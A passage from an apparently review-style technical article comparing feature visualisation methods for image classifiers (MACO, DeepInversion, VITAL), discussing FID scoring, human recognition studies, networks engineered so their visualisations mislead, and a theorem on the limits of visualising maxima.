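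MACO may be at a disadvantage too. The ResNet-50 recognised only 29.43% of the MACO images made from it, whereas in tests by Fel and colleagues, other networks recognised most of the MACO images. For inner neurons, Görgün and colleagues compared the activations from synthetic images with those from the 50 photographs that activated each neuron most. Averaged over 90 neurons, a MACO image produced a higher activation than a photograph only about 26% of the time, compared with 56% for a VITAL image. A method designed to maximise activation should do better, so the search may have worked on the small crops it used but not on the whole image.

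### Which network supplies the features for FID

On the DenseNet-121, DeepInversion has the best FID, 0.20, although CLIP recognises only one in ten of its images. *VITAL* says in its main text that the FID features came from a ResNet-50, but its supplement gives the scores for both networks, and the 0.20 was computed with the DenseNet-121's own features.

| Images from DenseNet-121 | FID, DenseNet-121 features | FID, ResNet-50 features | Recognised by CLIP |
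|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier coordinates | 1.63 | 409.89 | 4.87% |
| MACO | 1.80 | 418.60 | 9.33% |
| DeepInversion | 0.20 | 93.26 | 10.00% |
| VITAL | 0.27 | 79.40 | 58.70% |

When images made from the DenseNet-121 are scored with the ResNet-50's features, VITAL is ahead of DeepInversion. DeepInversion's score of 0.20 mainly confirms that it met its own objective, which was to match feature means and variances in the DenseNet-121. For images made from the ResNet-50, the two ways of scoring are the same, so there is no independent check on DeepInversion's lead (35.76 against 58.79 for VITAL).

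FIDs computed with different networks' features also have no common scale. If a network's features were all ten times smaller, every FID computed from them would be a hundred times smaller. An FID of 0.20 with DenseNet-121 features is therefore not necessarily better than one of 35.76 with ResNet-50 features.

Computing FID with a different network corrects the order but does not explain the whole gap between FID and CLIP's results. Even with the ResNet-50's features, DeepInversion's FID is only 17% worse than VITAL's, while CLIP recognises VITAL's images almost six times as often. The features of an ImageNet classifier omit much of what makes an image look right to a person, and a second ImageNet classifier probably omits much of the same. Görgün and colleagues show this with five dog breeds: in the last layer's features, DeepInversion's images lie among the photographs of the right breed,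 yet it is hard to see a dog in them.

### Early layers, late layers and batch size

Görgün and colleagues also matched the five stages of the ResNet-50 one at a time and compared the results by eye. Matching early stages produced mainly colours and textures, while matching later ones produced more of the object's shape but also more high-frequency noise. Matching the first and last stages together was enough for a good image, though they used all five for the final version.

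He et al. found that a student network needs almost none of the early layers' statistics, but an image apparently needs them to look natural. The evidence is only a few pictures, and VITAL matches the distributions of one class rather than those of the whole dataset.

DeepInversion also depends heavily on how many images it optimises together. When Görgün and colleagues reduced the batch from 64 images to one, CLIP's recognition of images from the ResNet-50 fell from 29.90% to 4.73% and the FID rose from 35.76 to 123.77, although the ResNet-50 still classified every image correctly. With no other images to balance it, a single image has to match the average of a thousand classes. VITAL avoids this problem because its targets come from the class it depicts.

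Where DeepInversion fails, another method can do better without using photographs. On the vision transformer ViT-L-32, which stores no batch statistics, Plug-In Inversion reached 38.47% CLIP recognition without photographs, compared with 17.53% for MACO and 55.97% for VITAL.

### What people recognise and what they can predict

Görgün and colleagues asked 58 people to rate from 1 to 5 how well an image fitted a class name, to rate how well an image of an inner neuron fitted the photographs that activate it, and to describe an image in their own words without any hint. VITAL did best in all three tasks. For the descriptions, a language model measured how close each one was to the correct class name, with 1 being a perfect match. The median similarity was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL than for MACO or DeepInversion.

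The free descriptions are the best evidence, because people who are given a class name know what to look for. The test with inner neurons favours VITAL, since people rated resemblance to the kind of patches that VITAL used as targets. All three parts also measure only whether people recognise something, so a training-set picture of a dog would do very well even if it revealed nothing about the network.

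A better test is whether people can predict what the network will do. Fel and colleagues showed 174 people visualisations of a class logit, then two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered by a square, and asked which copy would activate the logit more. People did significantly better with MACO's images than with images made in ordinary Fourier coordinates, which did not help significantly more than seeing no visualisation.

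Görgün and colleagues ran the same kind of test with 42 people. For four classes, people chose correctly 100% of the time with VITAL and with DeepInversion, 92.86% with MACO and 90.48% with Fourier coordinates. For nine inner neurons, the figures were 95.24% for VITAL, 88.89% for MACO and 87.30% for Fourier coordinates. The methods differ much less in these scores than in how recognisable their images are. The task may have been too easy, and Görgün and colleagues report no score for people who saw no visualisation. But these results give little reason to think that people learn more about the network from VITAL's clearer pictures of a class than from DeepInversion's.

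In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), participants had to decide which of two photographs strongly activated a unit. They did better after seeing other photographs than after seeing synthetic images, whether they saw one example or nine, and experts did no better than non-experts. With the most informative set of photographs, participants were right 91% of the time.

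### Networks built to show the wrong picture

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, asked whether a visualisation has to correspond to what a unit does at all. They built a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but whose visualisation shows a doughnut. It combines an existing feather unit with activation $F$, an existing doughnut unit with activation $D$, and a small classifier whose output $E$ is 1 for photographs and 0 for synthetic images. With a large constant $k$, the new unit computes

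$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}(D - kE) + \mathrm{ReLU}(F + kE - k)$$

Suppose $D = 3$, $F = 7$ and $k = 100$. For a photograph, the first term is ReLU(−97) = 0 and the second is 7, so the unit copies the feather unit. For a synthetic image, the first term is 3 and the second is ReLU(−93) = 0, so the unit copies the doughnut unit. The gradient then comes only from the doughnut unit, so the search produces an image of a doughnut.

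The small classifier was right 99.49% of the time, because an image that begins as noise is easy to tell from a photograph throughout the search. Geirhos and colleagues added such a circuit to every class unit in GoogLeNet, so that visualising a unit produced the visualisation of a different class. ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.15% to 68.74%. They could also make a unit's visualisation show the *Mona Lisa*.

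Another of their methods needs no classifier. It adds units whose bias is so negative that no photograph activates them. Ordinary visualisation drives activations well beyond their usual range, which switches these units on, and they then dominate the image. All 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 had nearly the same visualisation after this change, and the network's accuracy did not change.

Statistics matching would probably defeat these silent units, because it keeps activations close to their usual range. VITAL's sorting also gives the largest activation in each channel a target. Statistics matching might not defeat the circuit with the classifier, which only has to distinguish synthetic images from photographs. Geirhos and colleagues tested neither method.

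Few developers have a reason to build such networks, though a company might build one to hide something from an auditor. The circuits matter mainly as proof that a unit's visualisation can be completely unrelated to its behaviour on photographs.

### Do synthetic images take the same path?

Geirhos and colleagues then looked for a milder form of the same problem in an ordinary GoogLeNet. If a visualisation of "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units throughout the network as a photograph of a cat. To test this, they calculated the rank correlation between two images' activations in each layer, scaled so that, on average, two photographs of the same class score 1 and two of different classes score 0.

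Visualisations made with the method from *Feature Visualization* had similarity scores close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network, and the scores rose only in the last third. In the earlier layers, a synthetic cat resembled real cats no more than a photograph of a pizza did. Photographs from two other collections, one with no ImageNet classes, had much more similar activations within each class, so an ordinary change of dataset is not enough to explain the result.

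The test covered ten classes, one network and one method. Low similarity in the earliest layers is also to be expected, since a drawing of a cat differs from a photograph in colour and texture but can still show which features matter. Geirhos and colleagues accept this, but argue that similarity should be high in the middle layers, which respond to parts of objects.

Matching the statistics of every layer should raise the score, because it pulls the activations towards those of photographs. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) does something similar for a single photograph. It starts from the photograph instead of noise and raises a chosen logit, while penalising differences from the photograph's activations in an early layer. The resulting images correlate with photographs of the class more strongly than those photographs correlate with one another.

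Such a score is less impressive than it sounds because, as with FID, the method optimises something close to what the test measures. Scoring better than real photographs also suggests that the images are exaggerated. *Feature Accentuation* gives an example of how a natural-looking image can mislead. Raising the "school bus" logit on a photograph of an iguana produced a picture with bus-like features, although the network had detected nothing like a bus in the original. The paper recommends adding a map of the parts of the photograph that influenced the logit.

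Geirhos and colleagues point out a similar weakness in their own test. Suppose all cows in the training set stand on grass, and a unit responds only to the grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass the test, and the viewer would conclude that the unit detects cows.

### What a maximum says about the rest of a function

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that no refinement of the search can guarantee a reliable explanation as long as it only finds the images with the highest and lowest activations. Consider an image with two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1, and two possible units:

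$$f(x) = x_1, \qquad g(x) = 1 - x_2$$

Both $f$ and $g$ reach their minimum of 0 at the image (0, 1) and their maximum of 1 at (1, 0), so they can have identical visualisations. But for the image (1, 1), $f$ is 1 and $g$ is 0. Someone who has seen only the visualisations can't tell which unit they belong to, so the safest prediction for (1, 1) is 0.5, which is wrong by half the range either way.

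The theorem extends this to neural networks in general. For every unit and every way of interpreting visualisations, there is another unit with the same visualisations for which the worst prediction is off by at least

$$\frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

A person who always guessed the midpoint between the highest and lowest activations could do as well without looking at the images. Even knowing that the function never decreases as any pixel gets brighter does not improve the guarantee. The visualisations always suffice only for very simple functions, such as a straight line in a single variable.

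This result concerns the worst case and does not show how often ordinary training produces units that behave so differently from their visualisations, which Geirhos and colleagues leave as an open problem. People do predict activations better than chance, which is compatible with the theorem if trained units tend to be the kind that people expect. Limited evidence suggests that simpler units are easier to understand. Among 84 units of GoogLeNet, people did better on those whose gradient changed direction less at the start of the search, with a rank correlation of −0.36.

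The theorem as stated does not cover VITAL, because VITAL does not look for a maximum. The same difficulty remains, though, since a picture of what typical examples have in common does not establish how the unit responds to other images. Geirhos and colleagues make the same point about showing people the photographs that activate a unit most.

### A source of hypotheses

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that visualisations are suitable for exploration but not for confirmation, and should always be used with other evidence. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026) uses them to explore features inside Stable Diffusion, a network that generates images. For one feature, the search repeatedly drew coloured strokes from the top left to the bottom right. The pictures that activated the feature most shared no object or texture, but they were all composed along that diagonal.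 Szokalski and Modrzejewski say that the diagonal would not have been clear from these pictures alone.

The hypothesis is also easy to test by giving the network the same scene arranged along each diagonal and comparing the activations. If the activations did not differ, the hypothesis would be wrong, however convincing the strokes looked.

In the same work, the images depended heavily on the starting picture and the penalties, as well as on the network's feature. Without a starting picture, the search ended in high-frequency noise for every feature tried. The researchers obtained the starting pictures by strengthening the feature while Stable Diffusion generated an image. They tuned the penalties by eye, keeping the settings that gave the best-looking results. One penalty, which pulled the mean and standard deviation of the image's internal code towards 0 and 1, helped turn a muddy texture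 into something like a cable. The cable agreed with the pictures that most activated the feature, so the penalty may have helped the search find the right answer. But choosing settings because the result makes sense also favours images that meet the viewer's expectations.

*Probing the Probes* (2025) comes closer to using visualisations as confirmation. It tests whether a direction in a network's activations represents a concept such as "cat" or "pool table", and treats recognisable features in the optimised images as a sign that it does. It uses random transformations to avoid high-frequency artefacts. These transformations constrain the images fairly weakly, so the recognisable features probably come from the network. Even so, the direction could also respond to something other than the concept.

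### When the prior supplies the picture

Fel et al. and Görgün et al. both reject image generators as priors, because nobody can separate the generator's contribution from the network's. Photographs of the class raise the same difficulty. The dumbbells that Mordvintsev et al. obtained in 2015 had arms attached, and those arms could only have come from the network. If VITAL drew a dumbbell with an arm, the arm might be there only because it was in the reference photographs and some channels responded to it, even if the network's decision didn't depend on it.

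Görgün and colleagues measured how strongly the references affect the result by adding photographs of other classes to them. With 20 such photographs, CLIP's recognition of the generated images fell from 66.62% to 47.30%. The ResNet-50's own accuracy did not reflect this loss of clarity, as it still assigned 99.93% of the images to the intended class. The ResNet-50 had not changed, so the loss came entirely from the references.

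Less realistic images can also be more informative. Fel and colleagues removed the random crops, the added noise and a mask that hides unimportant areas when visualising features of FlexiViT, a vision transformer. The average logit rose from 5.12 to 11.7, while the FID worsened from 211.0 to 324.5. They note that an image may have to depart from the natural spectrum to reveal a misleading cue the network has learned.

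DeepInversion lies between these extremes. Its stored statistics describe all classes together, so they can supply a natural mix of colours and textures but not the shape of a particular animal. Anything specific to the class has to come from the network through the classification loss. A recognisable ear in a DeepInversion image is therefore better evidence about the network than the same ear in a VITAL image made without relevance weights. But it is only evidence that the ear helps raise the class's probability in that image. Testing whether the network relies on ears in photographs requires covering the ears and checking whether the prediction changes.
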